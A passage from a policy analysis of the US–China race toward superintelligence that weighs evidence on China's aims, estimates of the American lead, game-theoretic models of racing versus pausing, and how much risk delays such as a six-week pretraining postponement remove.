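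Another gap is that the advantage might not come from a single autonomous system. AI could design interceptors, sensors and drones that people then command, and an interceptor can defeat a missile without being able to plan a takeover. Katzke and Futerman reply, in effect, that superintelligence would be useful in war in large part because it could act autonomously. That is convincing for drone swarms but less so for weapons design.

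Even a government that accepts the whole argument might race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, which would end either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. A government that regards these outcomes as equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance that China builds one at 5%, it would hold back. The example assumes that building first stops China from building one, which a real government couldn't take for granted.

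### Is China racing for superintelligence?

In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote as if the Chinese government had not yet recognized the importance of AGI. He expected that to change and thought the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. Two years later, Chinese companies are clearly competing hard at the frontier. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) describes both countries as racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about them. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state has made superintelligence a national goal.

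Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investments suggested a race to AGI. They add that one would expect a real race to involve heavy government spending on frontier models, barriers to researchers changing countries, and secrecy. Instead, many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download them. This openness has continued, since one of China's best models at the end of 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight.

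Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and government, comes to a similar view in *America and China* (2026), an essay for the Hoover Institution. He says Beijing has focused explicitly on using AI to advance manufacturing and has avoided the apocalyptic talk of Silicon Valley. Beijing also wants its labs to buy Chinese chips, although Wang thinks these will take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. A government in a hurry to reach superintelligence would probably let its labs buy the best chips they could get.

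None of this is conclusive. Beijing may be accepting slower progress now so that nobody can cut off its chips later. Some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robotics is the better way to reach general intelligence, so a programme that looks like factory automation might lead there too. And Wang describes a state that has already brought its technology entrepreneurs under control and could do so again, so it could redirect the labs quickly if its priorities changed.

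An analyst should therefore treat "China is racing" as two claims. The first is that Chinese companies are trying to match the American frontier, which is almost certainly true. The public evidence is mostly against the second, that the Chinese state is mobilising to reach superintelligence first. The argument for racing needs this second claim unless a Chinese company that came first would in effect hand the advantage to its government.

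### How bad would it be if China won?

Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship because robots would obey orders that soldiers and police might refuse, and AI surveillance could check every citizen for dissent. He doesn't know which values are right, so he wants a world that can correct its mistakes. He says his worry is not simply that American values are better.

This argument is strong on life under such a government but weaker on what the government would do abroad. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a reply to Amodei, points out that a country's authoritarian internal politics don't by themselves make it a threat to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China, and Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he doesn't know the Chinese leadership's intentions.

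But past behaviour is a poor guide to what a state would do with a decisive advantage, because no state has ever had one over all its rivals at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, agree that a hostile state with such an advantage would be a grave threat even if it didn't impose its system on the world. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States.

Treating a Chinese lead as Chinese domination makes the harm from losing the race look too large. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in, since one country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had better robots, more factories and wider use of AI in its hospitals and offices. He is concerned with specific gaps, such as cyberattacks on American weapons that American systems can't detect or recover from. If nobody gains a decisive advantage, the country that comes second loses money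 and influence but has time to catch up.

People can overestimate the benefit of winning for a similar reason. Katzke and Futerman observe that whoever controls a superintelligence has the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. Winning would protect American democracy only if the winners chose to give up that power or somebody could make them.

Whether coming first is worth it also depends on how bad domination is compared with extinction. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might destroy the earth's atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Someone who agrees should accept some extra risk of Chinese domination to avoid a smaller risk of extinction. A government that cares only about its own survival would consider the two equally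 bad.

### How far ahead is the United States?

People usually measure the lead by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days that open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. Other sources compare scores at one moment. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a figure from Stanford's AI Index. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), uses the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

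| Source | Date or period | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Caixin Global | April 2026 | Top Chinese and US models | 2.7% in performance |
| Wang | 12 November 2026 | Chinese and US labs, by his own estimate | 6 to 9 months |
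| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the proprietary frontier | 93 days |
| Qi | Early December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top US model | 47 points against 65 |

These figures disagree partly because labs release models only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching a Chinese model to the American model just above or just below it will over- or underestimate the gap, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models and compare those.

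The choice of test matters even more. Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October 2026, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering and more questions that it keeps private. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. Qi thinks the new ranking is more sensible, because long, difficult tasks now distinguish strong models from weaker ones. If so, the low estimates of the gap may partly reflect tests that had become too easy.

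A lead of three to nine months is a reasonable range for released models, and six or seven months is the best single guess. The lead may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links a possible gap of up to nine months to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Qi suspects that recursive self-improvement is starting to help the American labs pull away. Labs may also have better models they haven't released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

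The lead in compute is much bigger. Wang says the United States has roughly seven times as much as China and that the gap is widening. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports an analysis in which Huawei reaches only 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2% in 2027 (ratios of 25 to 1 and 50 to 1). Wang's figure is closer to what an analyst needs, because it compares countries rather than chip companies, and Chinese labs also use smuggled chips and rent computing power abroad.

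China has an advantage in electricity. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added about 200. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that power would limit the largest training clusters more than chips would, which would have favoured China. So far chips have limited China more than power has, and its spare power can't make up for the shortage of chips.

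### Would speeding up change who wins?

A seven-month lead and seven times the compute suggest that the United States will probably stay ahead for some time without extra effort. This weakens the case for racing, because speeding up can only help if the country would otherwise have lost. If it already has a 90% chance of coming first, racing can raise that chance by at most 10 percentage points.

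Racing may add less than that, because part of China's progress comes from America's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the capabilities China develops with its own compute, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through means such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. To the extent that Chinese labs copy American work, faster American progress gives them something better to copy, so both countries speed up. The lead in months may barely change, while both have less time to make their systems safe.

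Aschenbrenner saw this problem. He thought that American labs' better algorithms might help them as much as a training cluster 10 or even 100 times as large, and that they would lose all of this advantage unless they improved their security. China might not even need the algorithms if it could steal a finished model, use it to automate AI research and then proceed with less caution. By his account, then, improving security is the most urgent step. Better security lengthens the lead without making anyone's AI more dangerous, and so do effective export controls.

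The length of the lead also creates some tension in the racing argument. A long lead makes domination more feasible but racing less necessary. With a short lead, speed matters more because the result is uncertain, but the winner may not be far enough ahead to dominate. Aschenbrenner says that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". The argument is strongest if self-improvement is fast enough to make a short lead decisive, but that is also when Katzke and Futerman expect control to be hardest.

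A government can reject the race for superintelligence and still want better AI than China in factories, laboratories and air defence. Katzke and Futerman treat keeping a general technological advantage as a separate policy, and Bauschard wants democracies to stay strong enough to deter aggression. Anyone who proposes to race should say whether they mean reaching superintelligence first or keeping a more general advantage.

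### What an analyst should write down

Putting numbers on the argument makes it easier to judge. The scale sets a world in which no country dominates at 0 and human extinction at −100. The prize (P) is how much better than 0 it would be for one's own country to dominate, and the loss (L) is how much worse than 0 it would be for the rival to dominate. The other two estimates are the chance that whoever comes first can dominate (D) and how much racing raises one's own chance of coming first (R).

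Moving a percentage point of probability from the rival's victory to one's own gains the prize and avoids the loss, but only if the winner can dominate. So the benefit of racing is D × R × (P + L). The ranges for the lead below come from the measurements above, and the other numbers are illustrative guesses:

| Estimate | Weak case for racing | Middle | Strong case for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize (P) | −10, because power corrupts the winner | 15 | 40 |
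| Cost of losing (L) | 20 | 60 | 100, as bad as extinction |
| Lead in released models | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Chance that the first owner can dominate (D) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Gain in the chance of coming first (R) | 2 points | 5 points | 15 points |
| Benefit of racing | 0.01 | 0.75 | 10.5 |

On this scale, a benefit of 0.75 is worth about 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk, so someone who holds the middle estimates should race only if they think racing adds less than that to the chance of extinction. The strong case would justify accepting an extra 10 percentage points, and the weak case almost none. The strong case combines a three-month lead with a 50% chance of domination, which requires very fast self-improvement. Anyone who relies on it should therefore expect a higher risk of losing control.

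Two people who disagree about racing can compare their columns to find the row where they differ. Better measurements of Chinese models may settle a disagreement about the size of the lead, but they won't settle one about how bad losing would be. These measurements go out of date with every major release, so the analyst should write the test and the date next to the number.

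## Work out the best reply to a rival that may race

A country that speeds up improves its chance of coming first only if its rival speeds up less, and slowing down makes the world safer only if the rival doesn't use the time to overtake. Each government's best policy therefore depends on the other's, and each has to choose without being sure what the other will do. Game theory is the mathematics of such choices. It can identify stable pairs of policies, called Nash equilibria, in which neither government would gain by changing its policy while the other kept to its own, but it can't predict what Beijing or Washington will do.

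### How the risk of catastrophe changes the game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. In it, police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings a lighter sentence whatever the other suspect does, so both betray, although both would have been better off staying silent. Many supporters of racing think AI development has the same structure. They argue that a country should race whatever its rival does, to win if the rival pauses and to avoid losing if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning in a payoff table to reject it.

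In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. Half a stag is better than a hare, so each hunter should wait if he expects the other to wait, and go after a hare if he expects the other to leave. Both waiting and both leaving are therefore stable, and the only obstacle to the better outcome is doubt about the other hunter.

The chance of catastrophe determines which of these games two countries are playing. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser, a catastrophe costs each country 90, and both stay at 0 if both pause. If both race, each is equally likely to win. With a 5% chance of catastrophe whenever anyone races, the payoffs are as follows, with this country's first:

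| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| This country races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

A country that races alone expects a payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. It does better by racing whether the rival pauses (5 against 0) or races (−4.5 against −14). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but neither will keep to a pause.

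If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the table becomes:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| This country races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

Racing alone is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so a country should pause if its rival does. If the rival races, racing is still better than pausing (−18 against −26), so the game is a stag hunt.

To find where the switch happens, let a safe win be worth W, let a catastrophe cost D, and let p be the chance of catastrophe if anyone races. A country that breaks a mutual pause expects (1 − p)W − pD, and it gets 0 if it keeps to the pause. Breaking the pause is a mistake when pD is larger than (1 − p)W, which happens when

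p > W / (W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good, a mutual pause is stable once the risk exceeds 10%. If the two are equal in size, the threshold is 50%. The middle estimates in the racing calculation above were a prize worth 15, a 20% chance that the winner could collect it, and a loss of 100 from extinction. A safe win is then worth 3, so the threshold is about 3%. Under the strong case for racing, it is about 17%.

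The harm from losing to the rival doesn't appear in the formula, because nobody loses while both sides pause. But it does affect how confident a country must be that its rival will pause. With the payoffs in the second table, a country should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing were as bad as a catastrophe, that threshold would rise to 80%. Someone who dreads a Chinese victory should therefore demand stronger evidence that China is pausing, but has no extra reason to break a pause that China is keeping.

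### Cutting safety a little at a time

Developers can also cut corners to varying degrees. In the best-known model of AI races, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of capability and chooses its level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A low e can mean goodwill, or just that a disaster would be far worse than losing.

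Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses s = Δ/e. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance.

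If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the average chance of disaster for two teams that are bitter enemies is 42%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 23%, and adding three teams raises it to 67%. The exact figures mean little, because nobody can measure capability or safety on these scales. But the model gives a clear reason to expect teams to be careless when a race is close, hostile and crowded.

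### Careful development as the alternative

A country can also keep developing AI without racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives A and the second receives B. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

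A country that accelerates against a careful rival improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they face a game like the stag hunt, which the report calls a coordination game. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the game changes from one type to the other at c = 24.

Accelerating is the best reply to a rival that accelerates, whatever the size of c. The rival has already imposed the full cost on both countries, so holding back only reduces the chance of coming first.

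Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, earning smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can then last even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that it earns better returns than acceleration before AGI arrives. If c is 14 in the example, acceleration gains 10 when AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, restraint has to earn about 1.1 more per round than acceleration. With a 50% chance, it has to earn 10 more. So restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. The condition may fail from the start, since a country that accelerates probably sells more AI before AGI arrives.

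### Pausing without giving up

In the two-state model of Roussel and colleagues, the 15% chance of catastrophe applies only if the winner was racing. A pausing state can still win, but it is less likely to. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. W now means the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1 (winner takes all).

Two more quantities determine who wins. One is the leader's advantage in capability. The other, σ, measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins. When it is large, luck matters more. If s is the safety level of a racing state (here 0.85), then racing against a state that pauses gives a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. With P as the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, the thresholds are:

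- A state keeps to a mutual pause if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.
- A state pauses even though its rival races if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1.

In these formulas e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and has nothing to do with enmity.

Suppose two equally capable states have W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, so B is 1.5. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins about 82% of the time. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. Breaking the pause is worth 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is less than 0.5 when C exceeds about 1.6. A mutual pause therefore holds if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

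Pausing alone is much harder to justify. If both states race, each expects a payoff of 0.425 − 0.15C. If one pauses while the other races, the pausing state expects 0.182 − 0.1226C. It gives up about a quarter of the value of a safe win to cut the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which is worthwhile only if C exceeds about 8.9.

The thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

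- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In *Trust*, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the stag hunt, and equal states are in it when C is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because this is its only good chance.

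The last world appears only when one state is well ahead. The formulas give the following thresholds for C, where racing instead of pausing makes up for a lead of 0.15:

| Lead | Laggard keeps to a mutual pause above | Leader pauses alone above | Laggard pauses alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

At a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races when C is between 1.4 and 3.6. In every unequal case, the laggard is harder to restrain than the leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar result.

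Most of these thresholds fall if the result is less predictable or winning matters less. For equal states, raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Assuming that a pause removes all danger favours pausing. If a state that paused and then won still ran a 5% risk, and pausing slowed it by the same amount, the thresholds for equal states would rise to about 2.7 and 13.8. But C could easily be larger than any of these figures for a government that takes extinction seriously. A mutual pause therefore looks realistic on this model, while a pause by one state alone is much more demanding.

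### Tan's case that catastrophe doesn't deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost, I, and takes the prize, V, if the AI is aligned. If it isn't, both states lose D. In the simplest version, the other state gets no share of the prize.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, deployment costs 8 and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. Each state's expected loss from catastrophe is then 20.

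- The leader expects 0.8V − 20 − 8.
- The follower expects −20.

The 20 appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever 0.8V is more than 8. A state will therefore deploy once the prize, V, is worth more than 10. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 35. Between 10 and 35, a state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose even more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

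A worse catastrophe makes this region larger. If D is 1,000 instead of 100, the states still deploy at a prize of 10, but deployment isn't worth its risks until the prize reaches 260. Nuclear deterrence works differently. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the prospect of a terrible war gives it a reason to hold back.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it gives its own AI an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's 70%, then deploying first reduces the expected loss by a tenth of D, or 10 when D is 100. This is more than the 8 that deployment costs, so the state would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most afraid of catastrophe may be the most eager to race. Katja Grace described the same temptation to race in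 TIME in 2023, using the example of a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, in which one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do so more carefully than Bob.

A warning shot, meaning a limited disaster, might convince both governments that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. That would raise D on both sides of the comparison, so it wouldn't change the decision, and a government that trusted its own safety more than its rival's would deploy sooner. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could make whoever deploys an uncertified AI forfeit a large deposit, or guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the example, the deposit would have to be 200, twice each state's loss from a catastrophe, or the share would have to be about 42%. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post such a deposit against global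 ruin.

### Why the models disagree

The disagreement is mostly about whether the race has already begun. Tan compares deploying first with deploying second and leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys. This is like looking only at the right-hand column of the payoff tables, where the rival races. When the risk is 20%, this country gets −26 or −18 in that column, and catastrophe accounts for 18 of the loss either way, so it cancels, as it does in the RAND model when the rival accelerates. In the left-hand column, where the rival pauses, catastrophe happens only if this country races, so the size of the loss from catastrophe matters a great deal.

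Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that firms can sometimes stop a race that has already begun. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the best AI gets ahead of that knowledge. If the firms are tied and only slightly ahead of safety knowledge, they can both stop until it catches up. If they are too far ahead, they keep racing, because waiting would take too long and be dangerous in itself.

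This model also has a middle range of risk in which racing and restraint are both stable. In one illustrative case, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and the range runs from a hazard rate of 0.5 to 1. If safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed, the range is 0.1 to 0.2. Faster safety research thus makes restraint possible at lower levels of risk.

The best reply also depends on whether a state that pauses can still win. In the first two tables it can't, so pausing achieves nothing if the rival races. Roussel and colleagues give the pausing state an 18% chance of winning when the two states are equal, so pausing makes a catastrophe slightly less likely.

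This effect in turn depends on the assumption, which Armstrong and colleagues share, that the winner's own care determines the risk. In Tan's basic version, both states have the same chance of building an aligned AI at any given time, so which of them deploys doesn't affect the risk. Who suffers from carelessness also matters, because a large enough risk deters people when they can escape it by being careful. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the careful player's payoff against a reckless one doesn't shrink as the risk grows. If players can choose only to be always safe or always unsafe, safety is the only stable outcome once the maximum risk exceeds about 92%.

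Tan's result is right for the situation it describes and is a good warning about the last weeks before deployment, but it doesn't describe the whole contest well. The public evidence doesn't show that the Chinese state is mobilising to reach superintelligence first, so an American government that treats a Chinese race as certain is assuming what it most needs to find out. The result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. In Tan's formula, the pressure to deploy first disappears if the loser can expect half the prize.

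The corollary about warning shots is therefore too strong. If an accident raised both governments' estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%, the second payoff table would apply instead of the first, and a mutual pause would become stable. But the accident would have to convince both governments before either concluded that the other would race regardless.

### Should a country run or stop when the race is close?

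Aschenbrenner thought a short lead made speed more important. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that a close race is the best time for a truce. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that rivalled good American ones and caused alarm in Washington.

They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, should probably run. Two runners who are level at the starting line should agree to cancel the race if they can, because each has a large chance of losing and people who dislike risk will give up a chance at the prize to avoid being killed.

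Goldstein and Salib add an argument about momentum. If AI speeds up its own development, each further step ahead may be worth more than the last. A country that already leads then has good reason to press on, but the first steps away from a tie bring little, and the rival can match them. This second argument is weaker than the first, because if small leads grow into large ones, the initial step is valuable for what it leads to, even if it brings little at the time.

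The thresholds of Roussel and colleagues help reconcile the two positions. A mutual pause is easiest to sustain at a tie, where it holds once C reaches 1.6, because neither state is so far behind that it wants to gamble. But a tie is also where the leader has most to fear from pausing alone. It would do so only if C were above 8.9, compared with 1.4 at a lead of 0.2. A close race therefore favours negotiating a pause over stopping without an agreement. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close races are the most dangerous because the teams can't make agreements.

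Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates when the states are nearly level. By their formulas, a small lead is worse than an exact tie, because racing is the only stable outcome up to C = 1.6 at a tie but up to C = 2.8 at a lead of 0.1. Nobody knows how to convert the American lead of six or seven months into these units. If that lead counts as small, the main difficulty is making a pause attractive to China. Giving the loser 30% of the value of a win would lower the threshold at a lead of 0.1 from 2.8 to about 1.7.

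### Is it better to know how far the rival has got?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their own surprise, that information makes a race more dangerous. With two bitter enemies and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 33% |
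| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows neither side's capability can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it takes full precautions. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader sees how close its rival is and cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. But with low enmity and small differences in capability, public information can be safer than private information.

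Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite. They assume that a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, some months after building it. A firm that secretly breaks a pause can then build a lead before its rival responds. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At moderate levels of risk, a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain, so firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress.

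The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and can't respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, observes that coordination over time doesn't arise in such a model. With no agreement to protect, a team that knows its rival's progress learns only how much safety it has to give up. The same knowledge discourages cheating when there is an agreement, because each side can respond to it.

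Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both states are far from AGI, because a leader that can see its rival is years away has time to be careful. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Monitoring therefore works best if the states set it up early and agree on what the loser will receive.

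Sharing research has a different effect from reporting progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every lab immediately publishes its capability findings, none can get ahead, so they all slow down to the pace they would choose together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and governments that regard AI as a weapon are unlikely to try immediate, full publication.

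### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but the real contest involves several companies and governments. More players usually make restraint harder. The same paper on shared hazard models three labs with a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race. A common limit on research effort would cut this to about 4%, but restraint by one lab would achieve much less, because its rivals would only partly slow down. States aren't single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that a US president also has to win elections, which may favour policies that look good within four years.

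Besides racing or pausing, a government could also spend more on safety while it continues development, or it could attack its rival's projects. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where the stable outcome is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring more economic growth. Adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation in this model too.

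Most of the models end when somebody wins. But the loser might still build its own superintelligence, perhaps with less care. The winner's caution would then protect nobody unless the winner could stop the loser from building it. Coming second could also be better than the models assume. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower may benefit from the leader's work, and that faster development could cause small accidents and a public backlash that erase the leader's advantage.

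The payoff tables also treat the rival's policy as something to guess, but each country influences what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it crucial that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Grace pointed out that governments can also talk, make commitments and observe whether the other side keeps them.

The most doubtful assumption may be that both governments see the same dangers. Abraham and colleagues assume this explicitly, and the payoff tables above use one probability for both countries. But suppose one government puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 1%. The second is in a prisoner's dilemma by its own estimate, so it will race whatever the first does. The first wants a mutual pause and would keep to one, but once it understands what its rival believes, its best reply is to race too.

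## Estimate what a slowdown buys

Most of the games above treat a pause as a switch that turns the danger off. In practice a slowdown buys some amount of time, and people use "delay" for three different quantities:

- *The delay of a training run* is how much later a company trains a particular model.
- *The delay of the dangerous capability* is how much later AI that could cause a catastrophe arrives.
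- *The reduction in risk* is how much less likely the catastrophe becomes.

A government wants to reduce risk, but it can only give orders about things like training runs. Delaying one run for a long time may barely reduce the risk.

### How six weeks became two or three days

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first big stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's two main reasons, which were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model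 and could be copied by a thief. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, modelled the postponement and found that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland says this is probably a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

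Both figures can be right, because pretraining is only one part of making better models. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so its staff and AI systems can keep looking for better algorithms and data, and the run that starts in January should benefit from whatever they find. Postponing the run may therefore hardly delay progress. The postponement also happens only once and applies to only one company.

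Slowing the research itself has a larger effect. Under a waiting period, a developer can't use a new frontier model for its own AI research until some time after training it. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and Anthropic is trying 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests such rules in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait can cause a longer delay because it applies again to each new model. The delay is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

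*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of its compute that a company spends on improving capabilities, perhaps at 15%. In the paper's example, a company that starts at 64% moves most of the freed compute to serving customers and some to safety.

| Measure | Estimate by | What arrives later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week postponement of pretraining | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
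| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
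| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | The "intelligence explosion" | About a year |

All these estimates come from one organisation's view of how AI research speeds itself up, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends combining a cap, for its immediate effect, with a waiting period, for its longer-term benefits.

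Outsiders also need to know that a delay is real. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish how they use their compute, and they want an independent auditor to check the figures.

### How much risk a delay removes

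Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a simple rule to convert time into safety. If the risk is p₀ today and safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, then after t years the risk is

p₀ × (1 − g)^t.

Starting from a risk of 20%, this gives:

| Delay of the dangerous capability | Safety work removes 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
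| 3 days | 19.98% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| 126 days | 19.3% | 15.7% | 9.0% |
| 1 year | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 5% | 0.2% |
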